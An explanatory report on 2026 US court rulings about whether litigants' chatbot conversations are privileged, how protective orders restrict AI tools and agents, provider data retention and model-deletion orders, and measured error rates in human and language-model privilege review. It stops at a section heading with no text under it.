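Two federal judges reached opposite results on February 10, 2026. In New York, Judge Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors in *United States v. Heppner* read a defendant's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Bradley Heppner was an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

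Rakoff found that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner had no reason to expect confidentiality. Under its privacy policy of February 2025, Anthropic collected prompts and answers, used them for training and could pass them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, since Heppner meant to discuss the reports with his lawyers. He suggested that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. In a footnote he added that any privileged advice Heppner typed in had lost its privilege, as it would have if Heppner had shared it with any other outsider. The documents were not work product either, because no lawyer had prepared or requested them and they did not reflect the lawyers' strategy.

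In Michigan, Sohyon Warner was representing herself in a discrimination suit against Gilbarco, and the company asked for everything concerning her use of AI tools. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) rejected the request both because it was late and on its merits. The federal work-product rule protects what a party prepares for a lawsuit, even if she has no lawyer. She loses that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. Patti wrote that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

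Seven weeks later, a magistrate judge in Colorado agreed with Patti in another employment case, *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. Dominguez Braswell (2026) pointed out that Google has access to millions of people's email, and asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all confidentiality. She thought the argument for privacy was stronger for chatbots, because companies design them to draw people into candid conversation. An opponent is also very unlikely to see the conversation unless a court orders someone to hand it over.

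These rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an emerging split over whether using a public AI tool waives work-product protection. But Rakoff found that Heppner's documents never had that protection, not that Heppner had waived it. The waiver in his footnote concerned attorney-client privilege, which disclosure to almost any outsider can end. A client who pastes a lawyer's advice into a consumer chatbot could therefore lose the privilege in that advice but still withhold the client's own trial notes in the same conversation from an opponent.

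The judges disagree about how much confidentiality a user can reasonably expect. Rakoff read the provider's privacy policy and concluded that Heppner could expect none. Dominguez Braswell accepted that providers collect user data for training and other purposes, but still thought it reasonable to expect some confidentiality.

### How far the facts explain the split

Dominguez Braswell gave two reasons why *Heppner* did not apply to Archie Morgan, the plaintiff in her case. First, *Heppner* was a criminal case, so the civil rule protecting a party's own work product did not govern it. Second, Heppner had acted independently of his lawyers, while Morgan represented himself.

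A Massachusetts case undermines the first reason. Earl Wade Shealy Jr. received a letter about a possible default on a loan and forwarded it, with documents from the deal, to his romantic partner, who used ChatGPT to analyse them and draft a reply. Shealy had a lawyer for the deal, but according to Epstein Becker Green, neither he nor his partner consulted one about this. In June 2026 the judge ordered Shealy to hand over the material and compared him to Heppner, although this was a civil case. She also wrote that AI is "a tool not a person". Patti used almost the same phrase to conclude that giving material to a tool discloses it to nobody, but the Massachusetts judge concluded that a tool's output cannot reveal the thinking of a lawyer or other representative, so it does not qualify for the strongest form of work-product protection.

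Whether the user had a lawyer explains more of the difference in outcomes. Self-represented litigants kept their AI conversations private in *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini v. Hayward*. In *Assini*, a New York court quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT records. Heppner and Shealy had lawyers but used AI without involving them.

The exception is Kris Tate, an executive who had lawyers but discussed his company's lawsuit with ChatGPT on his own initiative. In June 2026 the Texas Business Court protected most of the conversations. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026), by the head of an e-discovery company, attributes this to the Texas rule, which covers material prepared "by or for a party", and warns against relying on the decision elsewhere. That warning may be too strong, because the federal civil rule also covers documents prepared by or for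 a party. Rakoff was applying earlier appeal court decisions that treat the doctrine as a protection for lawyers' thinking. A judge in a federal civil case could instead follow the rule's text and agree with the Texas court.

Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* reports at least eight opinions on these questions in roughly four months. All came from trial-level judges, and no appeals court had reviewed any of them.

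The firm in the invented case is in a better position than Heppner was, because a lawyer wrote the memo, the firm chose the tool, and a business contract can forbid the provider to train on the text or share it. Rakoff's main reasons would then hardly apply. If someone at the manufacturer pasted the same memo into a personal chatbot account for a summary, the case would be much more like *Heppner*.

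### Protective orders apply a wider test

The firm also holds documents that the other side has produced under a protective order. Such an order usually lists who may see confidential material, such as lawyers, experts and court staff, and forbids disclosure to anyone else. As ACEDS points out, this ban is much wider than the rule on waiving work product, which concerns only disclosure to adversaries. A litigant may therefore break the order by sharing confidential material with a chatbot, even if the litigant is entitled to keep the conversation private.

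*Tate* illustrates both tests. The court let the executive withhold most of his conversations, but it ordered his company to identify every produced document he had put into ChatGPT. It did not decide whether he had breached the protective order. Many litigants could face that question, because people have been pasting documents into chatbots since 2022 under orders that never mention AI. Dominguez Braswell thought the order in *Morgan* arguably covered AI already, because it banned disclosure in general terms and a provider may store what it receives.

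Patti avoided the uncertainty by changing the order. In October 2025, the *Warner* court barred the parties from uploading confidential documents to "any AI platform" (Berman, 2025, *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)*). Less than four months later, Patti ruled that ChatGPT was a tool, not a person. The two rulings are consistent because the first protected Gilbarco's documents and the second protected Warner's thoughts about her case.

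AI agents raise a further difficulty because their users may never upload anything. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a December 2, 2026 ruling against Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark suit brought by Airbnb. Tillman gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to Airbnb's confidential files through his ChatGPT account. The protective order required him to certify in writing beforehand that Codex met the order's conditions on deletion, access and security, but he did not. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his drive, but conceded that Codex had reviewed an expert report.

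Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland found that he had violated the order. Even if the folder is on the user's computer, the model behind such an agent usually runs on the provider's servers, so the agent has to send the text of whatever it reads to those servers. A lawyer who connects an agent to a case folder should therefore assume that the protective order applies from that moment.

### What courts require before anyone uses an AI tool

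The order in *Morgan* has become a model for clauses written in advance. Morgan proposed allowing any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment", which Dominguez Braswell thought addressed hackers but not what the provider itself might do. She thought V2X's draft followed the details of its own contracts with AI companies. She instead wrote a clause that bars the parties from putting confidential information into an AI platform unless the provider's contract meets several conditions.

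The contract must prohibit the provider from storing or using inputs to train or improve its model. On the most natural reading, this prohibits storage only for those purposes, so a provider could keep prompts for 30 days to look for abuse if it did not also use them for training.

The contract must also forbid the provider from disclosing inputs to third parties unless the service cannot work without that disclosure. Many legal AI products need this exception because their makers rent a model from one company and servers from another. Each of those companies must accept obligations at least as protective as the court's order. A firm that buys such a product therefore has to find out who else handles its inputs.

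The provider must let the user remove or delete all confidential information on request. Finally, a party who believes that a tool qualifies must keep written documentation of these protections. The court can then check the contract in a dispute, but the contract shows only what the provider promised. The clause does not require anyone to test whether the provider keeps that promise.

Dominguez Braswell also ordered Morgan to name any AI platform he had already used for V2X's confidential information. Morgan argued that his choice of software was work product, but he could not explain how naming it would reveal his strategy.

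Prosecutors obtained stricter terms in *U.S. v. Hoskins*, a criminal case in Illinois. The agreed order, reproduced in EDRM (2026), requires defence lawyers to notify the government in writing, and receive its acknowledgement, before they use an AI tool on the evidence. They must describe the tool, certify that it does not keep the material for training or expose it to outsiders, and have everything deleted when the case ends. The order defines an AI tool as any automated system that uses statistical modelling or similar techniques to generate outputs, "whether cloud-based or otherwise", which, read literally, includes spam filters. The order also requires the defence to tell its opponent which software it is using, which is the information that Morgan tried to withhold.

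In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas extended restrictions on AI tools to documents not marked confidential. The plaintiffs live within three miles of a chemical plant and say its emissions injured them. An existing order effectively limited the parties to closed AI tools for confidential documents, meaning secure tools that do not use the material to train models for anyone else. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell granted the plant's owners the same protection for everything produced in the case.

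Mitchell relied partly on data protection law, since two of the defendants are subject to the GDPR and their employees had not agreed to have their data put into a public chatbot. She also accepted that documents from a chemical plant could help people who wanted to attack it. Her best argument was that large productions always include irrelevant material, and a company that expects all of it to end up in a public AI tool will hand over less or redact more.

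Mitchell's answer to one of the plaintiffs' objections was weaker. They pointed out that the order left them free to post the same documents on a public website, and asked what further harm a chatbot could do. She replied that public AI tools could make information available on an unprecedented scale, and that nobody could retrieve it from them. But documents are also hard to recall from the open internet, and AI companies collect much of their training text there, so the documents could still end up in training data despite the order.

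In *Litton v. Roblox*, a group of 28 related cases in California over harms allegedly caused by video games, the defendants wanted the court's model protective order to address the use of confidential information with AI. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang declined to add such a clause. According to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026), he thought it unnecessary because his own standing order already covered AI. That order warns that the owners of AI tools may keep what users enter, and it directs the parties to comply with any protective order and keep records that prove they did, such as their prompts.

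eDiscovery Today objects that this reasoning is circular. The standing order refers the parties to the protective order, which is the document the defendants wanted to change because it had no AI clause. EDRM adds that the standing order seems mainly concerned with what lawyers prepare for the court, whereas the defendants seem to have worried about how their opponents would handle documents outside it. Both criticisms are fair. Still, Kang's refusal was provisional. The parties may ask again in the next phase of discovery if they can show good cause.

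### Whether clawback from an AI tool is practically impossible

The plant's owners told Mitchell that clawing back a privileged document from an open AI tool would be "practically impossible" because the tool continually trains on what users submit. They provided no statement from a technical expert. The plaintiffs called the claim speculative but, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas noted, never answered it directly, so Mitchell accepted it. Since then, *Court Extends Protective Order’s AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials* (Boehning and Toal, 2026) has treated the claim as a general fact about public tools, and the *Hoskins* order has given it as a reason for its restrictions.

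The claim is true of only some documents, because a provider that trains on its users' conversations does so in stages. It first stores the conversation, may later select it for a training set, and then trains and releases a new model. The model that answered the prompt does not normally learn from it immediately. If the user deletes the conversation before the provider copies it into a training set, the document should never reach a model's weights. After training, deleting the conversation does not change the weights, and whether anything can remove the document's influence from them is a separate technical question.

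Many conversations are never used for training. OpenAI has let ChatGPT users keep their conversations out of training since April 2023. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would ask consumer users whether it could train on their conversations, and that it would keep new ones for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they did not. Before then it had generally not trained on consumer conversations, so training may have been a weaker ground in *Heppner* than the opinion suggests. Both companies promise not to train on business customers' data by default.

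"Practically impossible" is therefore a reasonable description when a document has reached the model's weights, but not when it is still in a chat history, and it has little relevance to a user who has switched training off. A judge may still prefer a ban on public tools, because it is easier to check which product somebody used than which settings they had chosen on a given day.

EDRM asks how a recipient who has uploaded an opponent's privileged document to an AI tool could "return, sequester, or destroy" it, as the clawback rule requires. If the tool meets the *Morgan* conditions, the recipient can delete the upload and ask the provider to confirm that no copy remains. In a consumer tool with training switched on, the recipient can delete the conversation but may be unable to find out whether the provider has already used the document for training.

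### The burden on people who cannot pay

These clauses burden some litigants much more than others. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that hers would rule out most, if not all, mainstream AI tools that are free or cheap. Qualifying accounts may be available only to organisations, or at a price that a person without a lawyer is unlikely to pay. She asked how such people would keep up as large firms spend heavily on better and more secure AI. Morgan had complained of the same gap, since the opposing law firm had its own AI systems.

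She imposed the restriction anyway because she thought the risk to confidentiality was real, but she tried to limit the harm it would do. The clause covers only information marked confidential, and she warned both sides against marking too much. Morgan could still use ordinary chatbots to learn the law, plan his case or draft documents, as long as he left out the confidential material.

In *Jeffries* the plaintiffs said that losing public tools would raise their costs, but they gave no figures. Mitchell replied that class actions are expensive anyway and that the rule applied equally to both sides. An equal rule can still burden the poorer side more, and Mitchell's reasoning is stronger against a class represented by lawyers than it would be against Morgan. Mitchell's order also covers every document produced, so a person in Morgan's position could enter almost none of the other side's documents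 into a free chatbot.

A litigant with a powerful enough computer could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on it, so that no outside company receives the text. The *Morgan* clause does not quite fit this case, because it requires a contract with an AI provider. A judge would probably allow it, but a cautious litigant would ask first. Tillman could not have used this argument, because only his files, not the model, were local.

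### What a right to delete reaches

The *Morgan* clause requires the ability to delete "all" confidential information on request, but a delete button may remove only one of the provider's copies. If a customer has to wait for an abuse-monitoring log to expire, they cannot delete it on request, so a strict judge might find that the account does not qualify. Where the provider offers zero data retention, it avoids most of the problem because there is little left to delete.

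Deleting confidential material from backups is harder, since a company cannot easily remove one document from a compressed copy of a whole system. Britain's data protection regulator accepts in its guidance on erasure that a backup may survive until the organisation overwrites it, provided nobody uses the data in the meantime. A contract can adopt the same rule by setting a date by which the last backup will expire and forbidding the provider to restore the document before then.

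A contract that requires a provider to delete "customer content" should say that the term includes embeddings (lists of numbers computed from a document's text), summaries, search indexes and any other data derived from the customer's documents. Otherwise, the provider might argue that an embedding is not the customer's document and need not be deleted, even though attackers can sometimes recover text from embeddings. Some recent protective orders already forbid people to give public AI platforms even a paraphrase of confidential material.

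Kang's standing order suggests that parties keep all prompts to prove compliance, but this creates another copy of any confidential text the prompts quote. A litigant who keeps these prompts must therefore protect them as carefully as the original documents, and must have permission to keep them after the case ends.

### When a court orders the provider to keep everything

A contract cannot stop a court from ordering the provider to preserve the customer's data. The *New York Times* and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that users' conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In response, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep even the conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

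According to OpenAI, the order did not cover customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, or developers with zero data retention. The company's usual deletion periods no longer applied to users of the free and ordinary paid versions, or to developers without zero retention. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new data ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to hold the data it had already set aside.

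In January 2026 Stein upheld an order in the copyright case requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations from the preserved data, with identifying details removed. Six weeks later, Rakoff cited that ruling when he rejected a criminal defendant's claim of privilege. He used it as support for the view that AI users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that a provider keeps in the normal course of its business.

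A litigant who accepted the *Morgan* conditions could face the same problem. The *Morgan* order binds the parties to that case but not a New York judge who orders the provider to keep its logs. The provider would have to follow the New York order, and its contract terms almost certainly allow longer retention where the law requires it. A good contract would at least require the provider to tell the customer about any such order, unless a court forbade it, so that the customer could ask the judge for an exemption.

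### Regulators' orders to delete models

A regulator may have more power over a provider than a customer does. Since 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models as well as the data used to build them. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had promised to delete users' photos when they closed their accounts but kept them. Its January 2021 settlement required it to delete those photos, the face embeddings it had made without users' consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In March 2022, the weight-loss company WW agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without parental permission. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photos from its facial recognition system and the algorithms derived from them.

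These FTC orders require companies to destroy the whole model, so nobody has to find one person's data in the weights. That was practical because the models were fairly small and did a single job. It would be less practical for a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users. No judge has had to decide whether the FTC can force a company to destroy a model, because the companies all settled.

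The FTC's reasoning could still help a business whose secrets a provider had misused. In January 2024, FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to honour their promises about customers' data, including commercially sensitive information, and reminded them that the agency had ordered other companies to delete models. If a provider promised the law firm not to train on its memo but trained on it anyway, the firm could report the provider to the FTC. The firm could not make the agency act, but it could bring a contract claim itself.

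European regulators have a similar power over personal data, such as the details of the German employee's illness. Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, covers cases where a company has unlawfully trained a model on personal data. A regulator may impose a fine, restrict the use of the model or order the company to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If that is not possible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole training set or the model itself, provided that the measure is proportionate. One employee's illness in one memo would hardly justify destroying a large commercial model, but it might justify retiring the small model that the firm fine-tuned on its own files.

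The opinion also requires a developer who claims that a model is anonymous to show that people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, whether by attacking it directly or by asking it questions. It is not enough that the model contains only numbers. Companies that use somebody else's model must check appropriately whether its developer trained it lawfully. If the model is in fact anonymous, its later use falls outside the GDPR even if the training broke the law, so a company accused of unlawful training has a strong reason to argue that its model is anonymous.

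### Secrecy enforced by hardware

Contracts and court orders rely on people to keep a secret after they have seen it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), named after non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), proposes giving the secret to software first. The paper starts from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer has to see an invention to judge what it is worth, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. Inventors who fear this reveal too little, so good deals fail.

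Suppose the manufacturer wants to sell its coating process to a competitor. Under the proposal, each company would send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also issues a signed statement of which program it is running, and both companies check this before they send anything. The manufacturer's agent then reveals the process to the competitor's agent, which judges what it is worth, and the two agents bargain within limits the companies have set. If they agree, the program releases the payment and the process together. If they do not, it erases everything, and the competitor learns only that there was no deal.

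Clawback can require a lawyer to return a memo, but it cannot make the lawyer forget what the memo said. In this system, if a deal fails, only a program on the other side has processed the confidential material, and the system wipes that program's memory.

The plan works only if the chip is secure enough that a dishonest buyer would expect to lose money by attacking it. In a simplified version of the calculation, the buyer gains the secret's value, *v*, if the attack goes undetected and pays a penalty, *P*, if caught. If the probability of getting caught is *q*, the attack is unprofitable when (1 − *q*)*v* is less than *qP*. With a 20% chance of getting caught and a penalty of $10 million, the chip protects secrets worth up to $2.5 million. In the paper's model, the seller of a more valuable invention should reveal only part of it, which still leaves both sides better off than revealing nothing.

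The agents might also bargain badly, paying too much for a worthless process or selling a valuable one too cheaply. The paper proposes capping what the buyer's agent may spend and setting a minimum that the seller's agent may accept, and in its model these limits preserve most of the benefit. They are less effective against an agent that gives away information in its messages. Even a price can reveal information, since a competitor can learn from a failed $5 million offer that the process works. The program would therefore have to let only the bare result leave the chip.

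These results concern a mathematical model of bargaining, and real chips are less secure than the plan requires. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from the protected environments of current Intel and AMD server chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so neither the manufacturer nor its competitor could safely let the other host the negotiation. They would need a contract with a third party to house the machine.

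## Measured error rates in privilege review

To decide whether a party took reasonable steps to protect its documents, a judge needs some idea of how many privileged documents an ordinary review misses. Few people have measured this, partly because companies don't like giving researchers their lawyers' advice. The main public evidence comes from emails that a federal regulator collected from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, during an investigation.

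### The 2010 test on Enron's email

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) compares search methods by giving research groups and companies the same problems. In 2010 one problem, Topic 304, was to search 455,449 Enron emails for every message that a lawyer could withhold as privileged or as work product. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010) reports the results. Maura Grossman was later the expert whose figures counted against Arena in *McDermott*.

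Two teams took part. Integreon, a discovery company, submitted one list of privileged messages. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, working with Backstop, submitted four lists, two meant to cover privileged messages and two meant to cover a broader class of potentially privileged ones. In each pair, one list was compiled with "families" (an email and its attachments) taken into account, and the other was not.

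The collection was too large to read in full, so the organisers checked the teams' work on a sample of 6,766 messages, about half of which neither team had flagged. A professional review firm judged the sample, and a senior lawyer, Michael Roman Geske, then gave final rulings on 536 messages. From the results, Cormack and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 messages, or 4.4% of the collection, were privileged.

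| List | Messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary-Backstop, broad, without families | 54,927 | 71.5% | 26.4% |
| Cleary-Backstop, broad, with families | 42,560 | 63.3% | 30.2% |
| Cleary-Backstop, narrow, without families | 13,737 | 27.1% | 40.2% |
| Cleary-Backstop, narrow, with families | 12,554 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Integreon | 2,961 | 7.2% | 49.4% |

The best list missed more than a quarter of the privileged messages, and almost three quarters of the messages on it were not privileged. It did better than the narrow lists mainly because the team flagged more messages. The sample suggests that more than 5,000 privileged messages were on none of the lists.

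A law firm preparing a real production would work much harder than these teams did. Cleary-Backstop reported 12.5 hours of preparation and read 1,500 documents by hand, while Integreon reported 31 hours and read 25 documents. Across the 22 lists submitted for the four problems that year, teams that read more documents tended to score better, but longer preparation made no detectable difference. The scores therefore reflect quick searches with 2010 software. The judgments behind the scores remain more useful, because they show how well professional reviewers recognise privilege.

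### How often reviewers get it wrong

Geske overturned 175 (33%) of the 536 first judgments that reached him. This 33% is not the reviewers' overall error rate, because the 536 were not chosen at random. The teams had appealed 237 of them, and the organisers chose many of the others because two readings of the same message had conflicted.

The review firm read 703 messages twice, and its two judgments matched 87% of the time. Most of these messages were plainly not privileged, though, which makes agreement easy. The firm marked 146 messages as privileged in at least one reading, but only 55 of those (38%) in both. A firm that relied on a single reading could therefore have withheld a very different set of messages if it had repeated the review.

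Vinjumur (2018), in *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*, separated the two kinds of mistake for 223 messages that reached Geske without an appeal or a conflict. The first reviewers had marked 62 of these as privileged, and Geske disagreed about 20. They had cleared the other 161, but he considered 31 of those privileged. The reviewers had therefore found 42 of the 73 messages he considered privileged, a recall of 58%.

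Vinjumur treats the 223 as a random sample, but the breakdown by Cormack and colleagues shows that at least 158 of them were messages that at least one team had flagged. The sample therefore contains too many borderline cases to give a recall rate for the whole collection. It does suggest that professional reviewers miss a lot of privileged material when the answer isn't obvious.

Vinjumur, Oard and Paik (2014), in *Assessing the reliability and reusability of an E-discovery privilege test collection*, compared reviewers' mistakes with the chance error from judging only a sample, and concluded that the mistakes were the larger problem. Geske looked at 40 messages that no team had flagged and one first reviewer had cleared, and found that two were privileged. Forty messages are far too few to give a reliable rate, but if 5% of all such messages were privileged, the collection would hold nearly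 twice as many privileged messages as the official estimate, and the best list's recall would fall from 71.5% to about 36%. The official scores correct only the judgments that Geske personally reviewed.

Senior lawyers disagree with each other too. In a small experiment for the dissertation, Vinjumur had two experienced litigators judge the same Enron messages. They agreed on 77 of the 89 messages that both decided. Of the 27 that at least one of them considered privileged, they agreed on only 15. Some apparent errors therefore reflect real doubt about how the law applies. A judge should not infer much carelessness from the release of a document that two good lawyers would disagree about. Arena's case was different because it had released messages it had exchanged with its own outside lawyers.

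The same experiment tested software that highlighted words, dates and people associated with privilege. Four lawyers whose results Vinjumur could compare found a larger share of the privileged messages with highlighting, but three of them also wrongly flagged more messages as privileged, and the lawyers worked no faster. They read different messages with and without highlighting, so differences between the two sets may explain part of the result.

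Vinjumur's *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery* (2015) also used the Enron judgments, to test whether privilege classifiers need a senior lawyer's labels to learn from. It trained simple classifiers on sets of about 280 messages, using the words in each message and the people who exchanged it. The best ones learned from the cheaper reviewers' labels on messages that had never gone to Geske. His labels were more useful than theirs in only one design, where both had labelled the same disputed messages. The test used just 252 messages, so the margins of error are wide, but a firm training software on its own files might reasonably start with typical documents and leave the contested ones for later.

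### What language models have added

Language models can take in much more of a message's meaning than those classifiers could. In *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026), Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues at Google simulated a privilege review by an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They built a synthetic set of 5,000 documents and had two attorneys label them.

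The agent classified each document ten times. If its answers varied by more than a chosen threshold, it passed the document to a lawyer. A lower threshold sent more documents to lawyers. The paper defines waiver risk as the share of privileged documents that the review wrongly clears for production. That should equal the share missed, which is 100% minus recall, but the reported figures differ:

| Who decided | Documents sent to lawyers | Reported waiver risk | Share missed, from reported recall |
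|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0% | 8.3% | 26% |
| Agent, threshold 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% | 18% |
| Agent, threshold 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% | 12% |
| Agent, threshold 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% | 8% |
| Lawyers alone | 100% | 0.4% | 4% |

The paper's main claim is that sending uncertain documents to lawyers cut waiver risk by up to 61%, from 8.3% to 3.2% at the middle threshold. The lowest threshold cut it by about 80%, but sent almost half of the documents to lawyers. If recall is the correct measure, the middle threshold reduced missed documents by 54%. Dividing by all the documents doesn't explain the gap between the two measures, because the share of privileged documents would then have to change from row to row. The reduction looks real on either measure, but 8.3% and 3.2% are not reliable estimates of the rate at which such an agent releases privileged documents.

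A synthetic set is useful for comparing review methods because each can be tested on the same documents against the same labels. Here it supports treating a model's inconsistency as a warning sign. It can't establish how many documents the agent would miss in a real company's email, where people use private jargon, copy in outsiders and bury legal advice in long threads. Checking for inconsistency also won't catch a document that the model gets wrong all ten times. The paper does not report how often the two attorneys agreed, so their labels may hide disagreement. A newer model might do much better than GPT-4o, but it would need its own test.

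Good results in finding relevant documents can't replace that test, because they are a poor guide to how well a firm finds privileged ones. In the 2010 exercise, Cleary-Backstop searched the Enron email for both privileged messages and messages about lobbying. Its lobbying list without families reached 57% recall and 71% precision, compared with 27% and 40% for the equivalent privilege list. A reader can usually tell from a message whether it concerns lobbying, but whether it is privileged may depend on who the recipients were, why they were writing and who else had already seen it. Relevant documents aren't always easier to find, though, since no list for either of the other two subjects that year reached 25% recall.

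Vendors' figures on privilege also need separate treatment. A buyer should ask who decided which documents were privileged, and whether anyone checked a random sample of those the software marked as not privileged. A vendor that checks only the flagged documents can measure precision, but not how many privileged documents the software missed, which is what matters to a client worried about waiver.

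### What a random check can find

Suppose a company reviews 100,000 documents before production, and 5,000 of them (5%) are privileged. If the review has a recall of 95% and no false positives, the company withholds 4,750 documents and produces the other 95,250. Of those, 250 are privileged, or about 0.26%.

That is comfortably within the rate of "well below 1%" that Grossman gave in *McDermott* for reviews with proper checks. But with these numbers, a much worse review that missed 19% of the privileged documents would also come in under 1%, because so many of the documents produced are ordinary ones. The share of privileged documents in a production is easy to calculate after a leak, but it depends on how many privileged documents there were to begin with as well as on the review's quality.

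Before sending the documents, the company could ask someone to read a random sample. If a fraction *r* of the production is privileged, the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains at least one privileged document is about 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.26%, that chance is 12% for a sample of 50 documents and 99.8% for a sample of 2,400, which would contain about six privileged documents on average.

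A random sample of 50 documents would almost certainly expose the problem in a production like Arena's, in which 24% of the documents were privileged. A sample that size is therefore enough to detect a disastrous search error, but not to show that a review was good. Even if the company had skipped the review and left all 5,000 privileged documents in, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 8% of the time.

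These calculations assume that whoever reads the sample recognises every privileged document in it. If that person recognises only 80%, the chance of finding at least one in the sample of 2,400 is still 99.4%, but the company will underestimate how many it has missed. A more experienced lawyer than the original reviewer should therefore read the sample, ideally without knowing what the original reviewer decided.

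### How much review is worth paying for

Reading 2,400 documents is cheap compared with reading all 95,250 again. Whether the company should go further depends on what a leak would cost. Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, in *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, propose that a lawyer should read a document only if leaving the decision to software has a higher expected cost than the reading. That expected cost is

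*E* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂

where *p*₁ is the chance of releasing a privileged document and *c*₁ is the cost of doing so, while *p*₂ and *c*₂ are the chance and cost of wrongly withholding an ordinary one. The second mistake can be expensive too. If a party withholds far too much, its opponent may challenge the whole review, and a list with a precision of 26%, like the best one in 2010, would invite that.

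In one of the paper's examples, paying a lawyer to read a document costs $5, and releasing a privileged document has a 2% chance of forcing a $100,000 settlement, so the expected cost of releasing one is $2,000. If the software is about to release a document, paying a lawyer to read it first is worthwhile when the chance that it is privileged exceeds 0.25%.

The company's production is close to the break-even point. Reading all 95,250 documents would cost $476,250, and disclosing the 250 privileged ones would cost an expected $500,000. A perfect second reading would just pay for itself, but one that caught only 80% of the privileged documents would save $400,000, less than the reading would cost. The paper's simplest model assumes that human reviewers never err, but the paper also gives a version that compares human and software errors.

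The company can do better by using software to rank the documents by risk. Suppose the 10,000 riskiest contain 200 of the 250 privileged documents. Suppose also that a non-waiver order would reduce the average cost of a leak from $2,000 to $500, because the company would keep its privilege even though its opponent had seen the document. The $500 is only an illustration. The paper does not discuss such orders, but its method can show their effect. The totals below include the cost of reading and the expected cost of the remaining leaks, assuming the lawyers catch every privileged document they read.

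| Second reading | Cost of reading | Privileged documents released | Total without an order | Total with an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 250 | $500,000 | $125,000 |
| The 10,000 riskiest documents | $50,000 | 50 | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Every document | $476,250 | 0 | $476,250 | $476,250 |

Reading only the riskiest documents is the cheapest choice in both cases. The order most affects the option of reading everything, which goes from costing slightly less than doing nothing to costing almost four times as much. If the order lowered the cost of a leak below $250, even reading only the riskiest documents would cost more than it saved.

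An order also removes a benefit of review that the formula leaves out. Without an order, the company has to prove under Rule 502(b) that it took reasonable steps to prevent disclosure. A second reading catches privileged documents and also provides evidence of care, which might save the privilege for those it missed. A judge who finds the precautions inadequate could hold that the company has lost the privilege in all 250 documents at once, so valuing each document separately is not quite right. With a properly worded order, the company needs review only to keep information away from its opponent.

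Keeping privileged documents from an opponent can still matter a lot, since no court order can make the opponent forget what it has read. A company might decide that disclosing routine correspondence with its lawyers would do little harm but that disclosing a folder of strategy memos would do a great deal, and have someone read every document in that folder whatever the order says.

Estimates of what these mistakes cost vary widely. Vinjumur asked two lawyers and a specialist in review software to estimate the costs in cases they knew. Their figures for producing a privileged document were $600, $100 and $1,000. If it costs $5 for a lawyer to read a document, a lawyer should read any document whose chance of being privileged is above 0.83%, 5% or 0.5%, respectively. The three may have had very different cases in mind, so they didn't necessarily disagree. Because the estimates vary so much,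 a company should try several before relying on the resulting threshold.

*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2019) extends the approach to a review that looks for relevant and privileged documents together. Vinjumur's dissertation tests this model on 199,328 Reuters news stories, using pairs of news topics to stand in for relevance and privilege. In one pair, software alone cost $26,000, a full manual review cost $227,000, and the model's mixture of the two cost $23,000. Most of the saving over manual review was on relevance, because checking every story for relevance at $1 each made up about $199,000 of the manual cost, while privilege review made up only about $28,000. The test also assumed that human reviewers make no errors, which is hard to accept given the Enron results.

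### Why these rates do not describe an agent

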